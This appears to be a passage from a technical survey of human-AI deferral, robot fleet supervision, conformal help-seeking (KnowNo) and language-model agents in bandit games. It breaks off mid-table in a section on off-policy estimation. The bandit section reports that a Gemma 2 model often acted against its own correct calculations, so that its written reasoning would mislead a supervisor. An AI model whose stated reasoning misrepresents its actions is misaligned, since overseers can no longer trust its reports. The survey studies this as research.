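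Regret is measured against the best fixed linear rule for choosing among answers and experts. Over $T$ cases it is of order $T^{2/3}$, or $\sqrt{T}$ if the learner's scores separate the options clearly enough. With two possible answers, three experts and the other scale factors set to 1, the full expressions come to about 5,650 and 1,240 for 10,000 cases, ignoring constants.

Experts also have limited time. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), deferred cases join a queue, which delays both the expert's answer and the learner's feedback. The best rule decides whether to defer a case by comparing the machine's confidence with a threshold that depends on the time and the backlog. A case worth deferring when the queue is empty may not be worth deferring when 30 others are waiting. The main analysis assumes that the learner already knows how often each level of confidence occurs and how much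 capacity the experts have, so regret includes only the loss from having to learn how accurate the machine is at each level.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) lets the machine correct an expert's answer instead of adopting it unchanged. If an operator consistently judges distances 10% too long, the machine can learn to shorten them. A mistaken correction worsens the current answer and distorts the choice of whom to ask next, so the analysis has to bound that bias.

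Regret may not suit every deferral problem. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) argues that "the best policy in hindsight" is ill-defined when the aim is both to perform well on new cases and to request few expert answers during training. For example, neither of two policies is best on both counts if one needs 10,000 expert answers and the other is slightly less accurate but needs only 500.

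### When the person changes too

Most of these methods assume that a person's behaviour stays stable while the machine learns, or changes only in ways the machine doesn't cause. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues concede that people often change their behaviour when control switches back and forth. A person who rarely drives may lose skill, and one who gets too many requests may tire.

Suppose a person has accidents on 2% of trips if they drive regularly but 6% if they drive only occasionally, while the machine has accidents on 4%. Once the machine does most of the driving, the person does worse in every test, so the learner keeps the machine in control. Over 10,000 trips, the machine has about 400 accidents. The standard regret is zero or less because the out-of-practice person would have had 600. But the person would have had 200 if they had driven throughout, so the policy regret is 200.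 A learner that treats the person's accident rate as fixed will not detect this regret.

One approach is to measure whatever makes the person change. If tiredness depends on hours awake, a learner that observes hours awake can treat them as context. McGuire and colleagues gave each simulated person different random patterns of sleep and work, and their learner overtook the best fixed table after about as many requests as before. KLempUCB did barely better than random choice. The researchers attribute this partly to its assumption that people it doesn't choose stay the same. But context helps only with changes the machine can observe, and lost skill may not be visible until the person has to take over.

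Duy and colleagues allow experts' accuracy to drift arbitrarily, as long as the sequence of accuracies is fixed before the learner makes its random choices. This covers an operator who tires towards the end of a shift, but excludes fatigue caused by repeated requests from the machine. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that their results could extend to people who respond to switching, provided the response is smooth.

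Restless bandits could directly represent how operators respond to work and rest, by treating each operator as an option whose state, such as fresh or tired, changes at one rate during work and another during rest. The designer would need to know or learn these rates, which would have to stay fixed. Dahiya and colleagues model only the robots this way.

Another option is the block method that bounds policy regret, in which the team would keep each division of labour long enough for the person to adjust before judging it. If a driver needs 100 trips to regain their skill, 10,000 trips allow fewer than 100 such trials, and during many of them the team would knowingly use an arrangement that looks worse.

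## Trials with physical robots and human operators

Researchers have tried some of these ideas on physical robots, or with people supervising simulated robots. The main trials measured stand-ins for regret instead of regret itself, such as how many tasks the robots completed, how often people intervened, and how often someone had to reset a robot by hand. Calculating regret exactly would require rerunning the trial under the comparator policy with everything else unchanged, which nobody can do.

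One trial used an algorithm from the regret literature. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) adapted LinUCB to a robot that picks up bites of food for people who need help eating. When a food is unfamiliar to the robot, the adapted algorithm, LinUCB-QG, weighs the benefit of asking the person against the predicted workload of another question. The workload model came from an online study of 106 people, 14 of whom had limited mobility. The team then tested the method on a simulated food dataset and with 19 people, including one with severe mobility limitations.

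### ThriftyDAgger: when a robot should ask

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) studied robots that learn by imitating a person and hand over control when they need help. A robot asks for help when its situation is novel, which it judges by training several copies of its policy on different samples of the data and measuring how much their actions disagree. It also asks when a learned estimate of its chance of finishing the task is low. For example, the robot may have seen a ring wedged against a peg many times but still need help with it.

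The operator sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of time steps. The robot sets each threshold at the level that only 1% of its past situations exceeded. This keeps requests near the budget only while new situations resemble old ones. In unfamiliar terrain, most situations could exceed the novelty threshold.

In the user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots that had to thread a ring over a cylinder. They used each of four methods for 350 time steps. With three of the methods, the robots requested help, and participants played a card-matching game between requests. With the fourth, HG-DAgger, participants had no game and watched all three robots continuously, intervening when they saw fit. The table shows averages per participant.

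| Method | Who decides when to intervene | Tasks completed | Interventions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 5.1 | 10.6 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |

Participants completed about half as many tasks when they watched full time as when ThriftyDAgger requested their help. This counts against designs that rely on a supervisor to notice every problem unprompted. But SafeDAgger interrupted participants most often, and they completed the fewest tasks with it, so requests help only if they come at the right moments.

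The physical trial used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to route a cable in a figure eight around four pegs. ThriftyDAgger completed 12 of 15 attempts alone and HG-DAgger completed 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a person available to help, both completed all 15. A robot that had only imitated recorded demonstrations never succeeded.

### Fleet-DAgger: which robot to help

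The restless-bandit models of how to divide operators' time among robots assume that the robots don't learn. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied fleets in which all robots run the same policy and each intervention provides new training data for it, so helping one robot can improve them all.

At each time step, Fleet-DAgger gives every robot a priority score and sends each free person to the unassisted robot with the highest score. People stay with a robot for a minimum time, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. The researchers' preferred version, C.U.R., ranks robots in this order:

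1. *Constraint.* Robots that can make no further progress until a person physically resets them.
2. *Uncertainty.* Robots whose policy is unsure what to do.
3. *Risk.* Robots with a high estimated chance of getting into a state that needs a reset.

At first, C.U.R. leaves stuck robots where they are, because the policy is still so poor that they would soon get stuck again. People's time is better spent demonstrating the task.

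Hoque and colleagues judged these rules by "return on human effort". For $M$ people and $N$ robots, it is the expected value of

$$\frac{M}{N} \cdot \frac{\text{total reward}}{1 + \text{total human time}}$$

In the experiments, each completed task counts as 1 and human time is measured in hundreds of steps. Suppose two people supervise four robots. A fleet that completes 100 tasks with 200 steps of help scores 16.7, while one that completes 60 tasks with 50 steps of help scores 20. The measure can therefore favour a fleet that completes fewer tasks. In one simulated task, ranking robots by uncertainty alone scored well early on because it used almost no human time, although the fleet completed very few tasks.

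Harm affects this score only through the time a reset takes and the tasks the robot misses meanwhile. Two accidents that take equally long to clear up count the same, even if one injured somebody. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that a safety-critical fleet might need a different objective, such as minimizing constraint violations.

The physical experiment used four ABB YuMi robot arms, divided between two sites half a mile apart. Each arm pushed a small cube towards a target. If the cube hit the edge of the workspace or ended up out of reach, a person had to move it back. Two of the researchers supervised the arms. The experiment compared C.U.R. with random priorities, a policy trained only on recorded demonstrations, and a rule based mainly on uncertainty. Each method had three trials of 250 steps, for a total of 12,000 pushes across all methods.

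C.U.R. had the highest return on human effort, the most successes, the fewest hard resets and the least idle time, but only "by a small margin". Hoque and colleagues suggest that risk is harder to estimate from camera images than from the exact positions available in a simulator. Human supervisors also choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a robot that imitates them may be uncertain when it doesn't need help. The paper's best-known figure, a return up to 8.8 times that of other methods, comes from simulations rather than this trial. In those simulations, ten trained programs took the place of human supervisors for 100 robots.

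One of those simulations shows that better performance can come with more total harm. A robot hand had to turn a cube, and each drop required a hard reset. In a test after training, the fleet trained with C.U.R. completed about 6,030 tasks and needed about 2,340 resets, while a fleet trained only on recorded demonstrations completed 70 tasks and needed 523. The C.U.R. fleet dropped the cube far less often per completed task, but more than four times as often in total.

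### Larger fleets since 2025

*HELP* (2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots, three times as many per person as in the Fleet-DAgger trial. Fleet-DAgger treats supervisors as interchangeable and assumes they can switch between robots instantly. HELP instead divides the work between one person who controls robots remotely from a virtual-reality station and another who walks the floor, resets the equipment and decides when a robot needs to be taken over. HELP therefore still depends on someone noticing problems, despite the results of the ThriftyDAgger study.

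*ARMADA* (2025) detects failures automatically and then lets a person share control. Over three rounds of evaluation, its rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for an earlier method called Sirius. ARMADA needed more intervention in the first round, so it had more room to improve. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pools what 96 robots learn. The single-robot method it uses for comparison learns from a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so an attempt that ends with a broken object gets the same reward as one that runs out of time.

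Human operators may intervene less often because the robots have improved, or because the robots have stopped detecting their own mistakes. A drop in interventions is therefore evidence of safety only alongside a separate count of failures.

### KnowNo: asking under a statistical guarantee

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask for help and guarantees a limit on the robot's failure rate. KnowNo uses a large language model to plan the robot's next step from a spoken or written instruction. Such models can be confidently wrong, and instructions are often ambiguous. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, choosing the metal one could start a fire.

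KnowNo relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep open:

1. The designers collect cases like those the robot will meet, 400 in the experiments, and label the right next step in each.
2. For each case, the language model proposes four possible steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
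3. The designers find the confidence level that the right step reached in the required share of cases.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option at or above that level. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

To keep the failure rate at or below 15%, the threshold is the probability that the correct step met or exceeded in 341 of the 400 cases. Suppose this threshold is 0.07. If the model assigns 0.6 to the plastic bowl and 0.3 to the metal bowl, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks the operator. If it assigns 0.95 and 0.03, only the plastic bowl is above the threshold, so the robot picks it up.

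The guarantee works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the other 400, its right step is equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs, so it falls below the level at most 15% of the time. This figure is an average over all the sets of 400 cases the designers might have drawn. To be 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 15% with the set they have, they need to calibrate for a rate of about 11%.

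In a task with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next. To make the guarantee cover the whole task, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences and score each one by the lowest confidence the model gave to any of its correct steps.

In one hardware trial, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. KnowNo completed 74% of tasks over 50 trials. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so it was still a long way from working without continuous human control. Simple Set, which uses the model's confidences without calibration, completed 72% over 50 trials and asked for help at 72% of steps. A robot that never asked for help completed 38%.

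The guarantee does not depend on how good the language model is, because a worse model leads to more requests for help. In tests without hardware on a set of kitchen tasks, KnowNo met its target with GPT-3.5, an older model, but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM-2L.

### A failure rate beside a regret bound

KnowNo's guarantee and a regret bound limit different quantities and rest on different assumptions.

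| | KnowNo | Regret bound for a learner such as EXP3 |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The share of tasks that fail | Total loss above the comparator's |
| What it needs in advance | Labelled cases from the same source as future ones | A limit on the loss in each round |
| What it needs from people | A correct answer to every request | Nothing |
| What breaks it | New conditions, wrong answers, errors in perception or movement | Losses beyond the limit, or traps |

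KnowNo's limit needs no comparator, which makes it closer to what DARPA asked for. But it limits the failure rate, not the total number of failures, so a 15% limit allows about 1,500 failures in 10,000 tasks. Unlike the bound on EXP3's average regret, the permitted rate does not fall with experience unless the designers recalibrate.

The 15% target failure rate is also an average over all kinds of cases. If one task in ten involves a metal bowl, the robot could put the bowl in the microwave every time and still meet the target. The rate doesn't distinguish between harmful and harmless failures either. If the robot asks for help and the right step is not among the options it kept, the person stops the operation, and this counts as a failure just as a fire would.

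With 400 calibration cases, the lowest failure rate that the method can guarantee with 99% confidence is about 1.1%. If a designer sets a lower target, the method keeps every option and the robot always asks for help.

The guarantee fails if the cases differ from those used for calibration. A robot calibrated in one kitchen may be confidently wrong in another, and KnowNo has no separate check for unfamiliar situations. Human error also weakens the guarantee. If the robot asks for help in 67% of tasks and people answer wrongly 5% of the time, their errors alone could add more than three percentage points to the failure rate.

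KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of plan. In a trial with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, above its target of 85%, but completed only 76% of tasks, because the robot sometimes made errors in perception or in carrying out the plan. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this gap by calibrating on complete attempts at a task, so that errors in movement also count. The paper also reports that other researchers have extended KnowNo to teams of robots.

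Another successor, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), presents a method meant to reduce unnecessary requests. Poor confidence scores leave too many options open, so the robot asks too often. The method estimates what the person wants separately from how well each possible action would achieve it. This helps when none of the robot's proposed actions is right, for example when they would all put a block in the same wrong hole.

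### A drone team with limited communication

The trials above used robots that worked independently. Martinez-Lorenzo, Hudack and colleagues (2021) tested a team that had to cooperate in *Preliminary Experimental Results of Context-Aware Teams of Multiple Autonomous Agents*. The journal version appeared in 2022. The work resembles what DARPA wanted from CREATE, but its stated funder is the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

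Each drone runs a continuous loop of perception, policy and decision. For perception, the drones can carry colour cameras, infrared cameras and radar. A neural network reduces the sensor data to a short list of targets and their positions, about five times a second. The policy uses this list to choose a state such as searching, following or returning to base. The decision stage turns that state into speed and position commands.

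The same loop operates at three levels. A single drone handles its own flying and tracking, a group of drones shares a task, and the whole team changes strategy when something important happens. Drones send each other only the observations that matter at the higher levels. This averages about one message every 100 seconds within a group and one every 200 seconds for changes of strategy, so the team can work over a poor radio link.

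Ten drones in three groups had to follow a person who got into a car, drove off and got out again.

| Group | Task | Drones that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the person and follow them to the car | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | Fly to set positions, track the car, and call group 3 when the person gets out | 3 of 4 tracked the car, and 1 of these made the call |
| 3 | Take off when called and follow the person | 1 of 3 |

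Martinez-Lorenzo and colleagues conclude that the team completed its mission, because at least one drone succeeded at every stage. But it succeeded only narrowly, since the handover relied on one drone to make the call and one to answer it. If each drone in the third group had an independent one-in-three chance of responding, all three would fail to respond in about 30% of missions. Lost messages could also affect all three at once, which would make total failure more likely.

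The paper reports results for one mission, with no baseline, so it can't show whether the three-level design worked better than a simpler one. It is more informative about causes of failure, reporting that shadows beside the car, wind, sensor calibration, antenna direction and messages lost over distance all affected performance. The drones also treated the first person they saw as the target, and the tracker could switch to somebody else if two people came close together. Following the wrong person could be a very serious mistake for a military team, but this was unlikely to happen in a test with one target in an open area.

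### What small trials can show about rare errors

A single failure in a small trial proves that an error is possible and may reveal its cause, but a run of successes is much weaker evidence that a system is reliable. The surgical robot completed all 15 attempts when a person could help, but a system that fails 18% of the time would also complete 15 in a row about 5% of the time. The 12,000 pushes in the Fleet-DAgger experiment are not independent tests, because consecutive pushes moved the same cube under nearly the same policy. Each method had only three trials.

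Researchers also choose tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as pushing a cube or sorting toy food. The trials therefore measure how often minor mistakes happen. Serious mistakes may have other causes, and people may supervise differently when lives are at stake.

A small trial can show more about a rare danger if the researchers create that danger on purpose, though they can only do this for dangers they have thought of. For example, they could put a metal bowl on the counter, unplug the microwave, and ask a kitchen robot 50 times to microwave "the bowl". Suppose the robot chooses the metal bowl without asking in 5 of those trials, and the situation comes up once in 1,000 tasks, according to records from real kitchens. The estimated rate of this mistake is then one in 10,000 tasks, which is too low to measure by running 50 ordinary tasks.

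## Controlled tests of language-model agents

Researchers can calculate regret exactly when a language model chooses among invented options in a text game, because they set the payoff of every option and can compute what the comparator would have earned. They could not do this in the trials with physical robots.

### How the tests work

In a typical test, the prompt describes a room with five buttons that give rewards at unknown rates. The model names a button, a program draws the reward, and the next prompt adds the result to the history. The model's weights stay fixed during the game, so it can learn only from the text of the prompt. Researchers repeat the game and plot regret against the number of rounds, next to curves for algorithms with proven bounds. The usual baseline is UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty as LinUCB does but ignores context. EXP3 is a weaker baseline here because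 it is designed for rewards chosen by an adversary, and these rewards are random.

The main problem in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) has five buttons. One gives a reward of 1 on 60% of presses, and the other four give the same reward on 40%. Each press of a wrong button therefore adds 0.2 to expected regret, whether or not that press is rewarded. A model that presses wrong buttons in 30 of 100 rounds has an expected regret of 6.

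### GPT-4 and the abandoned button

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with up to 32 prompt designs. Some prompts listed every past result, while others gave only the number of presses and average payoff for each button. Some included a hint to explore or a request to reason step by step.

In the most common failure, a model stopped pressing the best button for the rest of the game. It then received no more evidence about that button, so its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of 20 games of 500 rounds. The table shows results for games of 100 rounds. Reward is scaled so that always pressing a wrong button earns 0 on average and always pressing the best one earns 1. Greedy presses each button once and then always picks the one with the highest average reward.

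| Player | Median reward | Games with no press of the best button in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simplest prompt | 0.63 | 50% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% |
| GPT-4, most successful prompt | 0.47 | 0% |
| Thompson sampling, another standard algorithm | 0.47 | 1% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% |

GPT-4 with the simplest prompt ranked first by reward, although it abandoned the best button in half of its games. Over 100 rounds, a player that settles early on one button can earn a high reward by luck. Each GPT-4 figure also comes from only ten games, because every round requires a new query to the model.

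The successful prompt combined a hint to explore, a summary of the history and a reminder to reason step by step. In further games of 200 rounds, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in about one of 40 games (3%) with this prompt and about five of 40 (12%) when the full list of results replaced the summary. The difference could be chance, but no set-up without a summary succeeded in the main experiments either. In two other set-ups, GPT-4 never abandoned the best button, but only because it pressed all five about equally often to the end. A player that does this forever also has linear regret, of 0.16 per round.

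### Full feedback and hostile losses

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, gave models full feedback and had them answer with a probability for each action. The prompts did not ask the models to minimize regret. They compared the models with a form of Hedge and with follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm that adds random noise to each action's total loss and picks the action with the lowest result.

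GPT-4 usually passed the researchers' tests for sublinear regret when losses were random or followed a steady trend or a wave. It sometimes had lower regret than both comparison algorithms. In longer games of 500 rounds, GPT-4o's regret on one set of random losses grew roughly as $T^{0.85}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, compared with $T^{0.6}$ for a form of Hedge. At those rates, ten times as many rounds would multiply GPT-4o's regret by about 7 and Hedge's by about 4.

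One test checks whether average regret falls in more than half of the rounds, and the other checks whether the fitted exponent is below 1. Neither test proves that regret is sublinear. A learner with a regret of $0.2T + 3$ would pass both, although its average regret never drops below 0.2.

Park and colleagues also had models play repeated games with each other. Each player saw its own past payoffs but not the payoff table. The games included 50 random ones with three players and 50 with four. In most games, regret looked sublinear, and it was often lower than the algorithms' regret. But this was individual regret, which can be zero even when the team does badly. Park and colleagues left the efficiency of the joint outcome to future work.

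GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed to keep their regret sublinear on two simple loss sequences. In the first, the low-loss and high-loss actions swapped every round, with some noise added. GPT-4 had handled a textbook version without noise by detecting the pattern. In the second, an opponent assigned a loss of 10 to whichever action the model gave the higher probability and 0 to the other. A model that always gives the more likely action a probability of 0.8 loses 8 per round on average against this opponent. The better of the two fixed actions loses at most 5 per round on average, so the model's regret grows by at least 3 per round. Hedge keeps its regret sublinear against this opponent, who sets the losses before the action is randomly drawn.

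Summaries of the history had helped GPT-4 with random buttons, but they raised its regret on another textbook sequence of losses. When the prompt gave only each action's total loss, GPT-4 had much higher regret than the standard algorithms. With the full history, its regret was negative. Totals omit the order of the losses, so they are useful only when the order carries no information.

Park and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the successes. If training text pairs noisy reports of losses with the action that was truly best, then under idealized assumptions, a model that predicts this text perfectly will behave like follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm with sublinear regret. A fitted version of this theory predicted GPT-4's behaviour well where its regret was low, but not on the two sequences where it failed.

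"Do LLM Agents Have Regret?" also proposes a training objective, "regret-loss", to make failures like GPT-4's rarer. The training program samples many loss sequences, measures the model's regret on each, and adjusts the model to reduce it, giving the most weight to the sequences with the highest regret. This requires no labels for the right action. The paper proves that, for a very simple network, the best solution to one version of this objective is a known algorithm with sublinear regret. Small networks trained this way had sublinear regret on both of the sequences where GPT-4 did not, though GPT-4 did better in repeated games. The experiments did not include training a full-sized language model.

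### Greediness and how training changes it

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examined why models stop exploring, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only 6.5 buttons on average and the smallest tried four. The smallest also tended to repeat whatever action appeared most often in its prompt, even if that action earned low rewards.

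Part of the problem was that the largest model often failed to act on its own correct calculations. The researchers asked it to compute UCB's scores and then follow them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations, but pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In another 58% of them, it chose the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. A supervisor who read only the model's reasoning would have greatly overestimated how often it chose the right button.

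Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, with the payoffs as rewards. This lowered regret in both, and the smallest tried more buttons. Adding a bonus of 1 for pressing a button for the first time raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Forcing a model to press every button once at the start helped most, and brought the largest model close to UCB, because the models could use evidence but did not collect enough on their own.

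Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Greedy Wins* that training can also lower average regret while making a model more likely to abandon the best option. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on 50-round games with five buttons and tested them on 300-round games. One method showed the model worked examples of UCB's calculations. Two others used reinforcement learning, one with a reward based on the true regret of each choice and the other with a reward based on whether the choice matched UCB's. The table gives results for the larger model over 64 games.

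| Player | Share of presses on the best button | Games with no press of it in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63% | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | 79% | 0 |
| UCB | 81% | 3 |
| Model trained on examples of UCB | 81% | 4 |
| Model rewarded for low regret | 81% | 4 |
| Model rewarded for matching UCB | 86% | 6 |
| Greedy | 72% | 16 |

The model rewarded for matching UCB pressed the best button more often than UCB did, but gave up on it in six games instead of three. That difference could be chance. The model's own explanations suggest a real cause, however. In 98% of them, it used a formula that resembles UCB's but has a different bonus. For a button with $N$ presses after $t$ rounds, the two bonuses are

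$$\text{UCB: } 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{learned: } 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln (N+1)}{N}}$$

Suppose a button has been pressed twice and given low rewards. UCB's bonus for it is 0.70 after 50 rounds and 0.84 after 300, and it keeps rising until UCB tries the button again. The bonus the model learned stays at 0.37 however many rounds pass. Chen and colleagues explain that late in a game, UCB mostly picks the button with the highest average reward, so a model can earn most of the imitation reward by doing the same.

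A model trained on examples of UCB with payoffs of only 0 and 1 made frequent arithmetic errors when payoffs could be negative, and often did not act on its own calculations.

A language model can also do only part of the job. The 2025 paper *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* reports that models can pick a good action from past data in small problems but do worse in moderately sized ones. It found them much more useful for proposing a short list of actions from a large set, with a standard bandit algorithm then testing the actions on the list. The regret bound covers only those actions, just as EXP4's bound covers only the policies on its list.

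### Credit within a team

When several models work in sequence and share one result, each also has to learn which part of a failure was its own. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, address this for teams that act in a fixed order, such as a planner followed by a programmer. Let $a_1,\dots,a_k$ be the actions of the first $k$ members and $R$ the team's reward. The credit for member $k$ is

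$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}]$$

Member $k$'s credit is the change in the team's expected reward once member $k$ has acted. Suppose the reward is 1 if the program works and 0 if it fails, and a planner chooses equally often between plan X, after which the program works 80% of the time, and plan Y, after which it works 40% of the time. The expected reward before the planner chooses is 0.6. If the planner picks X and the programmer then writes a program that fails, the planner's credit is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the programmer's is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. MA-GRPO, a simpler method, gives every member the same signal, so this failure would also discourage the planner from choosing X, the better plan.

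COSAC has to estimate these expectations from a limited number of attempts:

1. The team makes a batch of attempts, each with one shared reward.
2. A regression estimates how much each member's action adds to that reward.
3. For each member, the program keeps the earlier actions fixed and samples how later members would respond, both to the action the member took and to alternatives. The regression scores these imagined attempts, so they require no further tests of the real outcome.
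4. The program updates the members in order, from first to last.

Deshmukh and colleagues measured regret in a simulated bandit where each team member had four actions and saw what earlier members had done. The members were simple policies, not language models. The table shows normalized regret, averaged over different strengths of interaction between members.

| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents | 8 agents | 10 agents |
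|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.102 |
| MA-GRPO | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| HA-GRPO | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.253 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0.273 |

COSAC performs slightly worse than MA-GRPO with two agents but 18% better with ten. HA-GRPO updates team members in sequence and reweights old data after each update, so errors in the weights multiply from one member to the next. C3 replays alternatives in the real environment, so it makes fewer updates from the same number of reward measurements.

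The regression assumes that contributions add up, so it works poorly when actions are valuable only in combination. In a two-player game that paid 1 when both choices were odd or both were even, and −1 otherwise, COSAC's regret was 0.144, worse than MA-GRPO's 0.104. Adding a term for every pair of actions lowered COSAC's regret to 0.084. A team of ten members with four actions each would need 720 pair terms, and terms for groups of three would add 7,680 more.

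The tests with language models were smaller. Four copies of Qwen3-0.6B answered ten science questions and earned a reward for agreeing on the right answer. A second team of four Qwen3-1.7B models planned, wrote, reviewed and finalized short programs. "Training regret" in these tests is 1 minus the average reward during training, so the comparator is a team that earns full marks every time. COSAC lowered training regret from 0.337 to 0.279 on the science questions and from 0.133 to 0.052 on programming. The programming result was statistically borderline, and one task produced 81% of the gain in average reward. Both measurements show how fast a team learned its training tasks but don't show how many mistakes it would make on new ones.

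### Organizations that learn from mistakes

A team can also learn from mistakes by changing how it divides and checks its work. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) simulates this for organizations of people and AI agents. All the actors are formulas with assumed error rates, so the results show how the learning rules behave, not how people or language models would.

In one simulation, an organization chooses among three workflows in each of 48 rounds and applies its choice to 4,096 tasks. Each completed task adds 1 to its score and each error subtracts 3. There are two equally common types of task. The broad workflow errs on 16% of both types, while the specialized workflow errs on 8% of one and 46% of the other. The organization can learn these rates only by paying to check samples. If it takes nearly all of its samples from the type that the specialized workflow does well,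 it may adopt that workflow, which is the most harmful of the three.

Regret is the value lost by not using the best workflow, excluding the cost of checking. With balanced samples and stable error rates, it averaged 0.029 per task when the organization discarded its evidence after every round and 0.002 when it kept all its evidence. The ranking changed when the specialized workflow improved halfway through to an 8% error rate on both types. The table shows value per task in that case, after all costs.

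| Evidence kept | All 48 rounds | Last 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.480 | 0.483 |
| Current round and previous eight | 0.576 | 0.722 |
| Current round only | 0.583 | 0.712 |

If an organization keeps the results of every round, new evidence has to outweigh 24 rounds of old failures. At these error rates, the specialized workflow would need about 33 new rounds for its average error to fall below the broad workflow's, and only 24 remain. If the organization uses only the previous eight rounds, about six new rounds are enough. Choosing how much history to keep involves the same tradeoff between discarding useful data and keeping outdated data that limits tracking regret in linear bandits.

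A second simulation shows how feedback can hide mistakes. One agent proposes an answer and three others review it, and each is right 90% of the time on its own. When reviewers never copied the proposal, all three agreed with it in 69% of cases and the majority was wrong in 3.5%. When they copied it 80% of the time, full agreement rose to 91% and the error rate to 9.6%. An organization that took agreement as a sign of quality would have thought the results were improving as they got worse. The error rate stayed at 3.5% when reviewers couldn't see the proposal.

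Better learning did not always increase net value. In one setting with heavy copying, an organization that kept buying evidence about its reviewers cut errors to 1.8%, but had a lower net value than one that used blind review throughout and bought no evidence. Lower regret in the choice of workflow can therefore accompany a worse overall result when regret excludes the cost of learning.

### From button games to real work

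Failures in these games are more likely to carry over to real work than successes. A model that abandons the best of five buttons has little chance of exploring hundreds of options well. But the models that failed were GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, which are old or small, and newer models may not fail in the same way.

The games are also short. Over 100 rounds with five buttons, EXP3's regret bound is about 40, while a player who never pressed the best button in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main problem would have an expected regret of only 20. At that length, even an algorithm with a proven bound has no useful guarantee. Schmied and colleagues found that their larger models had lower regret than UCB with 20 buttons and 50 rounds, and attributed this to the short game. UCB spends the first 20 rounds pressing each button once.

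Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that summarizing past results as averages helps little when a model has seen each option only a few times. With 100 kinds of situation and five actions, 500 rounds provide one result per combination on average, so the summary is as long as the history.

Every game gives an exact payoff immediately after each choice, but a software agent that deletes the wrong file may get no signal until someone looks for the file weeks later. Training on true regret also requires the average payoff of every option, including those the model did not choose.

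A model can look more capable than it is when the test problems are familiar. Bandit problems and their solutions appear in textbooks, and Park and colleagues found that GPT-4 handled a standard counterexample but failed on a noisy variant of it.

The bandit games contain no traps either, so the worst mistake a model can make is to stop exploring too soon. This makes greediness look like the main danger. If one button ended the game permanently, a greedy model that tried four of ten buttons at random would have a 40% chance of pressing it, while a model that followed the most successful remedy and pressed every button once would be certain to press it.

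## Records of systems in use

Once a team is in service, its operators have a log of what it did and what happened next. To calculate regret, they also need the comparator's loss, which isn't in the log because the comparator never acted.

Analysts can sometimes estimate the comparator's loss from the log if the team chose some of its actions at random. They can also use an outside benchmark, such as the record of human drivers in the same city. If neither is possible, they can count the harm without a comparison.

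### Estimating the comparator from the log

Using one policy's log to judge another policy is called off-policy estimation. The standard method, inverse-propensity estimation, corrects for missing results as EXP3 does, by dividing each observed loss by the probability of the action that produced it. For every round, the log must contain the situation $x_t$, the action $a_t$, the loss $\ell_t$ and the probability $p_t$ with which the team chose that action. If the comparator would choose action $a$ in situation $x$ with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$, the estimate of its total loss is

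$$\hat L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{p_t}\, \ell_t$$

Suppose a drone flies 10,000 sorties, half in calm weather and half in wind. It takes the northern route with probability 0.9 and the southern route with probability 0.1, regardless of the weather. The comparator takes the northern route in calm weather and the southern route in wind.

| Weather and route | Sorties | Damaging sorties | Weight on each | Estimate for the comparator |
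|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, north | 4,500 | 45 | 1/0.9 | 50 |
| Calm, south | 500 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
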